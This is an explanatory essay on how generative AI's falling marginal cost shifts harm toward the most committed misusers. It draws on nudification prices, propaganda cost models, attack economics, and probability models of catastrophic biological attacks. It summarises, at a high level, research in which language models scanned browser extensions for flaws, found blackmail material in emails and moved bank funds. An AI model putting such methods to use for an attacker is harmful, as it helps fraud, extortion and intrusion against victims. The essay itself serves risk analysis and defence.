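# Why near-zero marginal cost makes the most malicious user the one that matters

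## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Forging a photograph, writing a thousand scam letters or planning an attack once took skill, time and money, which limited how much harm one person could do. Generative AI systems, which produce text, images or computer code on request, have greatly reduced some of these requirements and nearly eliminated a few. The claim is that once an extra harmful item costs almost nothing to make, total harm depends on how much harm the most determined people want to do, and hardly at all on what the typical user does with the same tool. This could be true even if nearly every user were harmless.

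Fake sexual images of real people are a useful example because researchers have recorded their prices. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) examined twenty websites that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Before such sites, someone without technical skill had to pay a specialist, and specialists on one well-known forum charged an average of $87.50 for a video. The websites charged an average of $0.64 for an image and as little as $0.06, and some delivered in about fifteen seconds. A video is a bigger product than a doctored photograph, so the like-for-like fall in price is smaller than these figures suggest. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026) found that most tools offered some free use and that images cost as little as $1.

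The effort required fell along with the price. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) breaks the older procedure into four steps: find a capable tool, obtain and upload a photograph of the target, generate the fake in private, then post it somewhere else. Each step took effort. On the social network X, whose built-in chatbot Grok answers requests in public, one reply replaced all four steps. The photograph was often in the thread already, and the fake appeared there as a post.

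### Fixed and marginal cost

Economists separate the fixed cost of an activity, which a person pays once however much follows, from its marginal cost, which here means the cost in money, time and effort of producing one more item or making one more attempt. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out both for propaganda posts on social media. Using press reports of wages and quotas at Russian operations, Musser put the marginal cost of a hand-written post at about 44 cents, within a range from 6 cents to $1.91. A language model could produce the same post for between 0.06 and 2.4 cents at the prices of the time. A propagandist who must first spend a fixed sum FC to get a model working recovers it after

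FC / (w/L − IC)

posts, where w is a writer's hourly wage, L the number of posts a writer finishes in an hour, and IC the cost of running the model for one post. With 44 cents for w/L and 1 cent for IC, each dollar of fixed cost takes 2.33 posts to recover, so $10,000 of preparation pays for itself after some 23,000 posts. That is a bad bargain for someone who wants to publish fifty posts and a very good one for someone who wants to publish a million.

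Someone can do the harm without paying the fixed cost. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) predicted that large general-purpose models would lower the marginal cost of harmful content, and treated the initial cost of training one as affordable for most states. A private person can now avoid that cost by using an open-weight model, an AI model whose parameters anyone can download and run outside its developer's control. Nudification websites go further and charge by the image for the use of a working system.

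The marginal cost of producing an item can be close to zero, though, even when the marginal cost of doing harm with it is not. Musser expected most propagandists to keep a human reviewer, because consistency and quality matter to a campaign, and wages then make up most of the cost again. With a reviewer, a language model saves money roughly when the number of times faster it is to review a draft than to write a post exceeds the number of drafts needed to get a usable one. If one draft in four is good enough, reviewing has to be more than four times as fast as writing. Musser's cost estimate also leaves out fake accounts and distribution, which for some operations may cost more than the writing.

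### The typical user and the tail

If a tool's users are ranked by how much harm they would do with it, the typical, or median, user is the one in the middle, and the tail is the small group at the most harmful end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand people have an image generator: 950 never make a harmful fake, 49 make one each, and one person makes 5,000. The median user makes none, and the mean is about five, though nobody makes close to that number. Someone who studied only the median user would be right about 95% of these people but would learn nothing about who made the 5,049 fakes, 99% of which came from one person.

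Real distributions are harder to see. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, where some users post requests and others fulfil them. Over 41 days, 61 people who posted under a name and supplied at least five items each accounted for 4,981 items, or 20.66% of the total. Ten of the 61 made about two-thirds of those items, and the most prolific made 780. Output among these named posters looks like a tail, but about 91% of posts on the board carry no name, so the distribution of the other four-fifths of the items is unknown. They could have come from a few prolific anonymous posters or from several thousand people who each posted once.

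People also differ in how they respond to obstacles. A casual misuser does a little harm when it is easy but stops when it becomes awkward, risky or frowned on. A committed misuser wants to do harm, or to profit from it, and keeps trying despite obstacles and disapproval. Before generative AI existed, the security technologist Bruce Schneier drew a similar distinction in *Our Security Models Will Never Work* (2013), writing that restrictions on dangerous technology are better at keeping it from amateurs than from professionals.

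### Friction that holds a system together

*Levels of Friction* (2025), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, offers one explanation of why a fall in cost can cause problems even if most people are decent. Friction means any practical barrier to doing something, including paperwork, phone calls, taxes, laws and social norms. Mowshowitz sorts activities into seven levels, numbered 0 to 6. Level 0 is what happens by default, level 1 is what is legal and easy, and level 2 is what is available but annoying. Level 3 covers illegal or tricky acts, level 4 covers crimes the state works hard to stop, such as murder, and level 5 covers terrorism and nuclear weapons. Level 6 is what is physically impossible.

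Mowshowitz starts from the view that friction is bad and that most things should be easier. The exception is "load bearing" friction, which something useful depends on, and the essay gives five cases of it. Some friction discourages plainly destructive acts such as fraud. Some protects an offer that a ruthless person could exploit at scale, such as a generous returns policy. Some gives a signal its value, as when a handwritten thank-you note means something because it took time. Some rations a scarce resource, as the bother of applying for a job once limited the number of applications an employer had to read. The fifth case concerns relative friction. If one option becomes effortless while its rivals stay tedious, people become more likely to choose it.

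The argument is that people design systems around a nuisance, often without noticing. When the nuisance disappears and the rules stay the same, use grows until the system can no longer cope. Mowshowitz thinks current AI mostly moves tasks from level 2 to level 1 or 0. In software hiring, the essay reports, AI-assisted applications have already flooded the public portals, so only applicants who find a route that still has some friction get anywhere. Courts could be flooded in the same way if AI made filing cheap, because they rely on lawsuits being expensive and tedious. Defence against crime also relies on friction. Full protection against a determined fraudster costs far too much, so people settle for making fraud troublesome enough that the fraudster does not bother. On this view, more capable systems might later make acts at levels 3, 4 and 5 easy.

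Mowshowitz argues from cases and offers no measurements, and the cases do not all involve the same kind of person. The essay's main example is sports gambling in the United States, which went from available but annoying to advertised everywhere. Participation then rose sharply, as large numbers of ordinary people who had not previously gone to the trouble began to bet. Fraud may involve only a few people. The idea of load-bearing friction covers both the barrier that fails because many people get past it and the one that fails because one person gets past it ten thousand times.

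### Harm by volume and harm by a single act

The claim takes two forms, depending on whether the harm comes from many small acts or from a single one. Spam, fraud and fake images each add a little harm, so a filter that stops nine scam messages in ten removes about nine-tenths of the harm, provided the scammers do not respond by sending more. Other harms, such as the release of a pandemic pathogen, need only one success. If a defence stops nine attempts in ten to start a pandemic and the tenth succeeds, it has prevented almost none of the harm.

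Schneier stated the single-act form early and bluntly. He argued that as it gets easier for one member of a group to destroy the whole group, and as the group grows, the odds that somebody does it approach certainty. In a connected world the group is everyone on the planet, so security depends on "the weakest-controlled member of the weakest-controlled country". The computer scientist Bill Joy had expressed much the same fear in 2000, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has since revived it.

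The two forms need different evidence because "tail" means something different in each. Where harm accumulates, the tail is the heaviest producers, and investigators can in principle count what each one made. For a single act, the tail may be one person with no record of doing anything. Such catastrophes are also too rare to count, so researchers have to rely on probability models and on experiments that test one step in the process. Data showing that a few accounts send most of the world's spam would not be enough to establish how likely an engineered pandemic is.

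### Two effects of a fall in cost

When causing harm costs less, people who were already willing do more of it, and people whom the cost had held back begin. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and states might use AI, separates these two effects. It calls an AI system "efficient" if it completes a task faster or more cheaply than a person could, and "scalable" if adding computing power or copies lets it complete many more instances of the task. As efficient systems spread, more people can carry out an attack. If the systems are also scalable, people who could already attack can do so far more often, and targets once too poor to be worth the trouble become worth attacking. The report's example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster researches a particular victim and writes a message to fit. Automating the research and writing would let people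 attack victims whose language they don't speak, and would let established fraudsters target thousands of people this way instead of a few.

Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, use a curve to show how cheaper tools can add attackers. They arrange small groups that all want to carry out a chemical attack by net benefit, which is what each group expects to gain minus what the attack would cost it. Cheaper tools lower the costs without changing the motives, so the whole curve shifts to the right and more groups find an attack worthwhile. Cheaper tools also help the police and intelligence services, which pushes the curve back to the left. Chan and colleagues argue that the attackers gain more on balance, but their argument is conceptual, with no data behind the curve. They also thought the models of 2023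 were too weak to help with a chemical attack.

The total number of attempts doesn't show whether there are more attackers or each attacker is trying more often. If a hundred fraudsters make ten attempts a year each, doubling the number of fraudsters and doubling the attempts per fraudster both give 2,000 attempts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) separate these effects by modeling expected harm as the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. They estimated how AI changes each factor in nine kinds of cyberattack, and no single factor drove the increase across all nine. Most of those estimates came from language models playing the part of experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact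 numbers for decisions.

The claim about the most malicious user relies on the first effect. Newcomers are by definition people who were stopped by cost, so they sit nearer the casual end of the ranking. Gibson and colleagues describe such people when they write that nudification sites erased the friction that might once have stopped "casual curiosity". *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) also lists a larger pool of capable adversaries first among the results of cheap synthetic content, ahead of the shorter time between intending an attack and carrying it out. If newcomers do most of the added harm, the restraint of fairly ordinary people matters more than the claim implies.

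### Uplift, misuse evaluation and norms

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Murray and colleagues divide it into a better chance of success per attack, more attacks, and the ability to reach richer or better-defended victims. An uplift study is an experiment that compares people with and without AI access on the same tasks. The claim matters for these studies because the average gain among ordinary volunteers may be a poor predictor of a committed misuser's gain.

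A misuse evaluation is any test of whether an AI system could help someone do harm, or whether its safeguards would stop them. The claim matters for these tests because a safeguard that stops a typical user at the first refusal may not stop someone prepared to try five hundred times. Some researchers already want evaluations to cover more than a model's abilities. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians track consumer prices, to find out when AI makes a real difference to an attacker's time and labour. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) also considers who adopts the tool, since an opportunist and a government would do different damage with the same phishing aid.

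A norms-based defence works by changing what people think is acceptable, through education, codes of conduct or social disapproval. The claim matters for this defence because disapproval restrains only people who mind it, and a committed misuser, as defined here, does not mind it enough to stop. A chokepoint is a service that many offenders depend on and few firms supply, such as payment processing or DNA synthesis. Closing one does not rely on the offender's conscience. The nudification sites that Gibson and colleagues examined took payment through Visa, Stripe and PayPal, but also through cryptocurrency gateways.

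## Economic models of who does more when costs fall

If a convincing fake takes an evening of skilled work, someone who thinks of little else can make a few hundred in a year, and someone who tries it once out of spite makes one. The first person does far more harm, but the hours in a day limit the difference. Automation removes that limit. The casual misuser makes a few more fakes than before and loses interest, while the committed one leaves a program running overnight. Each person's output then depends mostly on how many fakes they want to make. This argument assumes that people differ far more in what they want than in the hours they have.

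Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a million people use a tool and every harmful item does the same amount of harm. Of these users, 990,000 never misuse the tool, 9,900 are casual misusers and 100 are committed misusers. Working by hand, each casual misuser makes one harmful item and each committed misuser makes 50. With automation, each casual misuser makes 10 and each committed misuser makes 100,000. In the last column of the table, misusers still have automation, but only 100 of each committed misuser's items have any effect.

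| | By hand | Automated | Automated, with a limit on effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective items from casual misusers | 9,900 | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| Effective items from committed misusers | 5,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Committed misusers' share of the harm | 34% | 99% | 9% |
| Fall in harm if half the casual misusers stop | 33% | 0.5% | 45% |

When the work is done by hand, casual misusers cause about two-thirds of the harm, so persuading half of them to stop cuts the total by about a third. After automation, persuading half of them to stop barely reduces the total. It removes 49,500 items, while stopping one committed misuser removes 100,000.

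The shares depend on the ratio between the two groups' output. If automation had multiplied everybody's output by a thousand, the committed would still cause 34% of a much larger total. A fall in cost therefore supports the claim only if the committed increase their output far more than others do. Even if cheaper tools also increased the number of casual misusers tenfold, the committed would still cause 91% of the harm.

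Misusers make up 1% of users in every column, so counting them would miss the change completely. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) count misuses rather than misusers when they consider whether society should restrict an AI capability. They weigh the number of misuses, multiplied by their average harm, against the number and average value of legitimate uses. They also consider how often a restriction would affect the wrong person. With the invented numbers, a safeguard that wrongly blocked 1% of harmless users would inconvenience 9,900 people, or 99 for every committed misuser.

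In the last column the result reverses. The committed misusers' share of the harm falls to 9%, well below its level when everyone worked by hand. They would each need 990 effective items to cause half the harm. This reversal depends on the kind of limit. A filter that stopped 99.9% of everybody's items would leave the committed misusers with 99% of the remaining harm. The claim fails under saturation, where the first hundred items use up the available victims or attention and the next 99,900 have no effect.

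Limited time constrains an individual more than an organisation, which can pay for other people's time or take it by force. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied scams in which a stranger builds a romance or friendship by text message over several weeks, then steers the victim into a fake investment. They interviewed 145 insiders, 115 of them low-level workers, most of whom had survived trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did the scripted work of making contact and building trust. The other 13% took the money, laundered it and managed the operation. The syndicates overcame the limit on hours, but to do so they had to house and feed a captive workforce in buildings that police can raid.

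Language models were already widely used in these organisations, and a small trial suggests that they could handle more of the conversations. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with a human operator and a language-model agent, believing both to be human. The compliance rate for requests was 46% for the agent and 18% for the human. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few participants, and complying with a request in an experiment is very different from handing over savings.

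Some committed attackers don't aim to launch many attacks. Murray and colleagues estimated that AI would generally increase the number of cyberattacks but reduce the number launched by the most capable espionage groups.

### Why a cheap attack can still lose money

Much of the economics of saturation comes from computer security. In a series of papers, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research asked why people who ignore security advice so rarely come to harm. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley 2010) divides attacks by how their cost grows with the number of targets. Let C(N) be the cost of attacking N people. An attack is scalable if C(2N) < 2C(N), meaning that doubling the number of targets less than doubles the cost. It is non-scalable if every extra target costs as much as the last, as when each one takes somebody's time.

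Herley's example is a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If it also cost $2,800 to run, an attacker with the same budget who spent an hour of minimum-wage labour on each target could reach 386 people, about 900,000 times fewer. Better messages can't make up for that difference. In an experiment Herley cites, personalised phishing emails fooled 72% of recipients and generic ones fooled 16%, a success rate only 4.5 times higher. An attacker who works by hand therefore has to find people worth far more than average, which is possible only if wealth is concentrated in a few people and attackers can see who they are. The labour each target required limited what one offender could do, and it also kept careful attacks away from ordinary people.

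Bulk senders can spend very little on each message. Herley calculates that in the campaign that earned $2,800 from 350 million messages, personalisation that raised the yield 4.5 times would have paid only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each message. Language models may not be cheap enough for that. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, describes the marginal cost of a tailored lure as very low. It lists the price of one small model, GPT-5.4 mini, as $0.75 per million input tokens, a token being a word or part of one. At that price, having the model read a 1,000-token profile of one recipient costs $0.00075, about 37 times Herley's limit. A fraud that takes thousands of dollars from each victim can easily cover this cost, but the bulk campaign could not, so whether a marginal cost is "near zero" depends on how much each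 item earns.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that the cost of an attack is never quite zero. If it were, criminals would attack everybody all the time, and the current volume of spam would be surprisingly low. Setting up an attack costs something, as does finding new victims once the first batch has run out, and turning access into money is often the hardest part. For an attacker who wants a profit, the average gain must exceed the average cost across all attempts, including failures.

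Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, write the attacker's expected profit, in slightly simplified notation, as

(1 − S) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + pₙGₙ) − C(n)

where S is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, each p is the chance that a particular person succumbs, each G is what the attacker would gain from that person, and C(n) is the cost of attacking all n of them. The attacker pays to attack the whole population but collects only from those who succumb.

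Suppose that 1% of bank customers use their dog's name as a password, that a program could discover the dog's name for 1% of people, and that it could discover the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people tried. If that account holds $100, the return is $100 per million people. But because the attack is simple, others will try it too. If a hundred attackers reach the same account, each can expect a hundredth of its contents, which lowers the expected return to $1 per million people attacked.

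In the invented example, those collisions mean that a hundred committed misusers with the same tools don't do a hundred times the harm of one if they are all emptying the same accounts. Careless customers also get some protection from the caution of others. Once most customers choose good passwords, guessing passwords is no longer profitable, so those who kept bad ones escape as well. Florêncio and Herley even argue that everybody can be careless so long as they are careless in different ways, because no single attack then works on enough people.

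Attackers have difficulty picking out good victims in advance when good victims are rare. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and that an attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to make a profit. The attacker must then find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. For comparison, Herley cites figures showing that mammograms flag women who have breast cancer about 14.5 times as often as women who don't.

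Then the attacker has to get the money out. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they notice them, so thieves rely on "money mules", who accept a transfer and send the money on in an irreversible form. Each mule can be used for one or two transfers. Herley concludes that thieves run short of mules long before they run short of stolen passwords. A thief who used AI to steal ten times as many passwords would face the same shortage.

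All of this assumes that the attacker is a stranger who wants money. Florêncio and Herley leave out attackers who want revenge or fame, who are curious, or who are after one particular person. Someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate has already chosen the target, doesn't need to make money from it, and may do most of the harm with a single image. The profit condition restrains spam and fraud much more than abuse or terrorism.

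### Sums, weakest links and best shots

In a 1983 study of public goods, which benefit everyone regardless of who pays for them, the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three ways that individual efforts can combine into an overall result. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with the defence of a city. If the strength of the city wall depends on all the builders' work together, the sum of their efforts counts. If the enemy will climb over the wall at its lowest point, only the smallest effort counts, which is the weakest-link case. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, only the largest effort counts, which economists call the best shot.

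Harm by volume is the sum of what every misuser does, so the most malicious users may or may not account for most of it, as the table shows. Harm by a single act is closer to a best-shot problem for the attackers, because a million harmless users do not offset one success. For the defenders, the same event is a weakest-link problem, because an attacker who needs a dangerous material has to find only one careless supplier.

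The rules also affect how hard people try. Varian shows that when a defence depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the person with the most to gain relative to cost does all the work and the others free ride. When it depends on the weakest link, the person with the least to gain sets the level for everyone, since nobody benefits from doing more than the person who does least. Adding people makes the system more reliable in the first case and less reliable in the second. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found experimentally that people free ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, as the theory predicts. Their experiments concerned contributions to a shared good, so they are better evidence about defenders than about attackers.

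Varian then adds an attacker. Let c be the defender's cost per unit of effort and v the value to the defender of a working system. Let d be the attacker's cost per unit of effort and w the value to the attacker of breaking it. The chance of failure depends on the difference between their efforts. If c/v is smaller than d/w, the attacker stops trying and the defender makes just enough effort to deter further attacks. If d/w is smaller, the defender has to make as much effort as it can and the attacker keeps attacking.

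In this model, a steady fall in the attacker's cost has no effect until d/w drops below c/v, when the attacker returns. A strong desire to do harm raises w, which lowers d/w just as a lower cost does, so a committed misuser keeps going at a cost that stops a casual one. But if AI reduces the defender's cost in the same proportion as the attacker's, the balance does not change.

### Attention as the scarce resource

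In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor questioned whether cheaper production would change much. They wrote shortly after someone leaked LLaMA, a language model Meta had meant to share only with researchers. They agreed with the philosopher Seth Lazar that the cost of producing lies is not what limits influence operations. If so, a propagandist whose thousand posts go unread gains nothing from posting a million more, and the last column of the table applies.

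Fake accounts and distribution, which Musser's estimate left out, still cost money no matter how cheap the text becomes. Anderljung and Hazell point out that platforms could make authentic-looking accounts harder to get by checking identity documents or charging a small subscription. Herley discusses a similar remedy for bulk attacks in general. Even a tiny charge per target makes the total cost grow in proportion to the number of targets, so the attack no longer scales.

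On fraud, Narayanan and Kapoor relied on an argument from *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012). Herley counts people who take up a scammer's effort but never pay as false positives. An absurd story about a Nigerian fortune puts off sceptics at the start, so anyone who replies is more likely to pay. A better-written email could therefore reduce the scammer's profit by attracting people who later see through it.

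This argument depends on conversation being expensive. If a language model does the talking, as it did in the trial by Gressel and colleagues, a scammer can afford many more conversations that lead nowhere and has less reason to discourage sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated something like this, as they thought personalised conversation, more than cheap messages, was probably the biggest threat from language models in fraud and disinformation.

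They also wrote that people should rethink the risk if no reports of malicious use of language models appeared in the next few months. At the time, they knew of no documented case apart from a research study. Reports of fraud have since appeared, as the interviews with scam workers show. The objection has held up better for propaganda, since several AI-assisted campaigns have drawn very little attention.

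### Tailored attacks on small targets

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct reply to Herley's economics. They accept Herley's starting point and model the value of an attack as the profit from each victim multiplied by the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit for it. Attackers have therefore had to choose between hitting millions of people with one generic attack and putting great effort into a single rich target. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models will let them do both.

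One opportunity for criminals is software that few people use. A program with 10,000 users is easier to break into than one with ten million, but not a thousand times easier, so criminals have mostly ignored such programs. The researchers had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, inspect the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than a thousand users. It reported 54 as vulnerable, and the researchers confirmed that 19 were, three of them seriously. The run cost $270, and they judged that such an attack would not yet be profitable. The average reward for reporting a flaw of this type was $501, even at companies with millions of users.

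The other opportunity is to tailor the attack to each victim. Ordinary ransomware locks files and demands payment because nearly everyone wants their files back, but something else on the computer may be worth more to its owner. Carlini and colleagues took the published emails of 150 employees of Enron, the failed energy company, and had a model describe everyone each employee wrote to. With no further help, it identified a man who was having an affair with a colleague, which a blackmailer could exploit. Running the model over the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, too much for most blackmail schemes. In another test, a model operated a bank's website well enough to send $500 to an account the researchers chose, at a cost of about $3. The bank's real defences would have required a second confirmation, the kind of check that S represents in Florêncio and Herley's formula.

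Automated tailoring undermines the dog's-name argument. People's different kinds of carelessness had protected them because no single program could exploit them all. A model that can search each computer's contents might find a password on one and evidence of an affair on another, at much the same cost. Such searches have also been getting cheaper. GPT-4o-mini cost less than a hundredth as much as GPT-4 did at launch, and was better at finding passwords in the Enron emails.

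Carlini and colleagues assume the attacker is an established criminal group with technical skill but limited money and staff time. They expected the models of 2025 to add little to what a well-funded state could already do. On this account, the people who do more when costs fall are those who already had the will and skill but lacked the time. That supports the claim about committed misusers, though it leaves out what newcomers might do.

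Carlini and colleagues think that a model's mistakes matter little to such a group. If 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses 10% of the value. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) takes the same view of attackers who want the largest total profit from many victims. But this is true only if failures cost almost nothing, which Herley doubted. In the extension test, 35 of the 54 reports were false alarms, and the researchers had to check every report by hand.

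In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) account for that labour by adding the cost of generating reports to the cost of checking them, then dividing by the number that prove genuine. For the extensions, the model's bill alone is about $14 per confirmed flaw. If checking each report took an hour of an expert's time at $50, an invented figure, the total would be about $156 per confirmed flaw. Most of that would be labour, so the attacker would still face a version of the old cap until checking was automated too.

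Carlini and colleagues wrote that language models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software, but models have improved a great deal since the extension test. In 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported 271 flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found in a single version, and rated 180 of them as high severity. Pesoli and colleagues nevertheless argue that cheaper discovery does not produce a matching rise in successful attacks. Turning a flaw into a reliable, stealthy break-in takes more work, and in 2024 one broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for a working method of breaking into iPhones. Criminals also have other ways in. Pesoli and colleagues cite figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that attackers got into 20% of breached organisations by exploiting software flaws, 22% by abusing login details and 16% by phishing.

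Defenders can search for flaws with the same models, so both costs in Varian's comparison fall. Pesoli and colleagues expect the shortage to move to the people who check reports and write and release fixes. A large browser maker can pay for such people, but the owner of a small extension may be inattentive. When Carlini and colleagues wrote to the developers of the vulnerable extensions, only one replied, and that developer fixed the problem.

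Another response is to push the attacker's costs back up. Herley suggested phantom targets, such as fake bank accounts that exist only to waste a criminal's effort. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) adapts the idea to intruders who use AI, proposing decoy systems that remember each intruder's earlier visits so that the decoy stays convincing and the intruder keeps spending resources on it. A decoy's value then depends on how much it costs the attacker relative to the defender. Design changes cut the defender's cost per session by about 63% compared with a decoy run entirely by a language model. Raising the attacker's costs may be harder, because an intruder who pays for computing instead of hours of work can afford to waste a good deal of it.

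## Probability models of rare, catastrophic attackers

Making intruders waste money reduces the number of break-ins, but when a single act could cause a catastrophe, researchers want to know the chance that anyone succeeds. No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, so researchers estimate how many people could cause one and how likely each is to try.

### The chance of at least one attack

Let N be the number of people able to carry out a catastrophic attack, and p the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The chance that a particular person does not attack is 1 − p. If people decide independently, the chance that none of them attacks is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one attack is

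1 − (1 − p)^N

The table takes p to be one in ten million.

| People able to attack | Expected attacks in a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 10 | 99.995% |

People's intentions are the same in every row. Each person remains very unlikely to attack, and the risk rises only because more people are able to attack.

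Measures that change people's minds reduce the yearly risk by a smaller proportion as N grows. Halving p would cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.05% among 10,000 capable people, from 63% to 39% among 10 million, and only from 99.995% to 99.3% among 100 million.

In reality p varies from person to person, and the yearly risk then depends roughly on the sum of everyone's individual chances. If ten million people each have a one-in-ten-million chance of attacking in a given year, those chances add up to 1 and the risk is 63%. If ten of them each have a one-in-ten chance and the other 9,999,990 would never attack, the sum is still 1 and the risk is 65%. The formula therefore gives nearly the same answer whether the danger comes from a few very malicious people or is spread thinly over everybody. The formula is enough to explain why wider access is dangerous, but showing that the most malicious users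 are the ones who matter requires evidence about how p varies, which is much harder to get.

### A bound on how long a civilisation lasts

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied the same reasoning to an astronomical puzzle, the absence of any signal from other civilisations. The model has two parameters. E is the number of people, groups or states that control some means of ending civilisation, and P is the yearly chance that any one of them uses it. The chance of surviving y years is

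(1 − P)^(Ey)

Half of all such civilisations are gone after about 0.7/(E × P) years, and their average lifespan must be less than 1/(E × P) years. The bound follows the same logic as throwing a die, where a one-in-six chance of a six on each throw means an average wait of six throws.

To estimate E, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. About 180,000 people were named on five or more. If P were one in ten million, a civilisation with that many capable people would have an even chance of ending within 39 years, and an average lifespan of less than 56 years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need a P of about one in 260 million. If the number of capable people grows by 1% a year, a civilisation that would otherwise have an even chance of lasting 600 years has an even chance of lasting only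 about 190.

These very short lifespans follow from strong assumptions. In the model, the weapon never fails and its first use ends civilisation. The 180,000 authors stand in for people who might be able to exploit a technique that nobody had yet described, and could not end civilisation themselves. For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts E at about 2, the leaders of the United States and Russia, because E counts only those who can both obtain a weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. Better defences would also lower E. P covers accidents and incompetence as well as malice, so even if the result were right, careless people might account for much of the danger.

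### Chains of steps

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modeled who would most likely be responsible if a biological catastrophe occurred. In their model, an attack is a chain of independent steps, all of which must succeed. Actors' power, meaning their resources and skill, follows a power law, so a great many actors have little of it and very few have a lot. The chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for strong ones.

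In a simplified example with invented numbers, 10,000 weak actors and 10 strong ones all attempt an attack. The weak actors pass each step 10% of the time, and the strong ones pass each step 90% of the time.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, 10,000 weak actors | Expected successes, 10 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 |

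With four or more steps, the culprit is probably one of the ten strong actors, even though weak actors outnumber them a thousand to one. The culprit is more likely to be a weak actor when there are three steps or fewer. Sandberg and Nelson's full model likewise found that the expected perpetrator is a powerful actor, but that weak actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of steps falls. In the example, a tool that removed two steps from a four-step chain would multiply the weak actors' successes by a hundred and increase the strong actors' by less than a quarter.

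Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, describes the paper as arguing that disgruntled students and amateur biologists, as a class, make up most of the danger. But according to the paper's abstract, this is true only when the chain is short.

Montague relies more on another of its findings, that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does most to limit what actors can achieve. He argues that the hardest step by far is finding out whether a newly designed organism would spread in the outside world. How well an organism spreads depends mostly on its surroundings, including the bodies and habits of the people it infects, so nobody can calculate it from the design alone. Finding out requires slow and expensive testing, and neither better biotechnology nor AI removes the shortage of real-world data. In the two-group example, suppose that strong actors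 pass this step half the time and weak ones once in a million attempts. Even if every other step became trivial, the strong actors would have five expected successes and the weak ones 0.01.

Montague concludes that only a well-resourced actor who means to do harm could cause a global biological catastrophe. He estimates, by reasoning rather than measurement, that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones. His conclusion also depends on the attacker needing a new disease. He sets aside known diseases, which already spread, because doctors would recognise them and might have vaccines. But a known disease could still kill a great many people before doctors contained it, so a weak actor who couldn't cause a global catastrophe might be able to cause a lesser one.

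### Ability and motive

Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) contrasted nuclear weapons, which needed rare materials and protected information, with newer technologies that small groups might use for mass destruction without large facilities. Amodei draws on it in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) to argue that a catastrophe takes both ability and motive, and that the two have seldom occurred in the same person. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, all of which people who want to kill strangers at random usually lack.

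If that is right, the people in N have so far had an unusually low p. Amodei fears that AI will add people with a higher p by giving a "disturbed loner" the skills of a trained virologist. The risk would then grow faster than the number of capable people.

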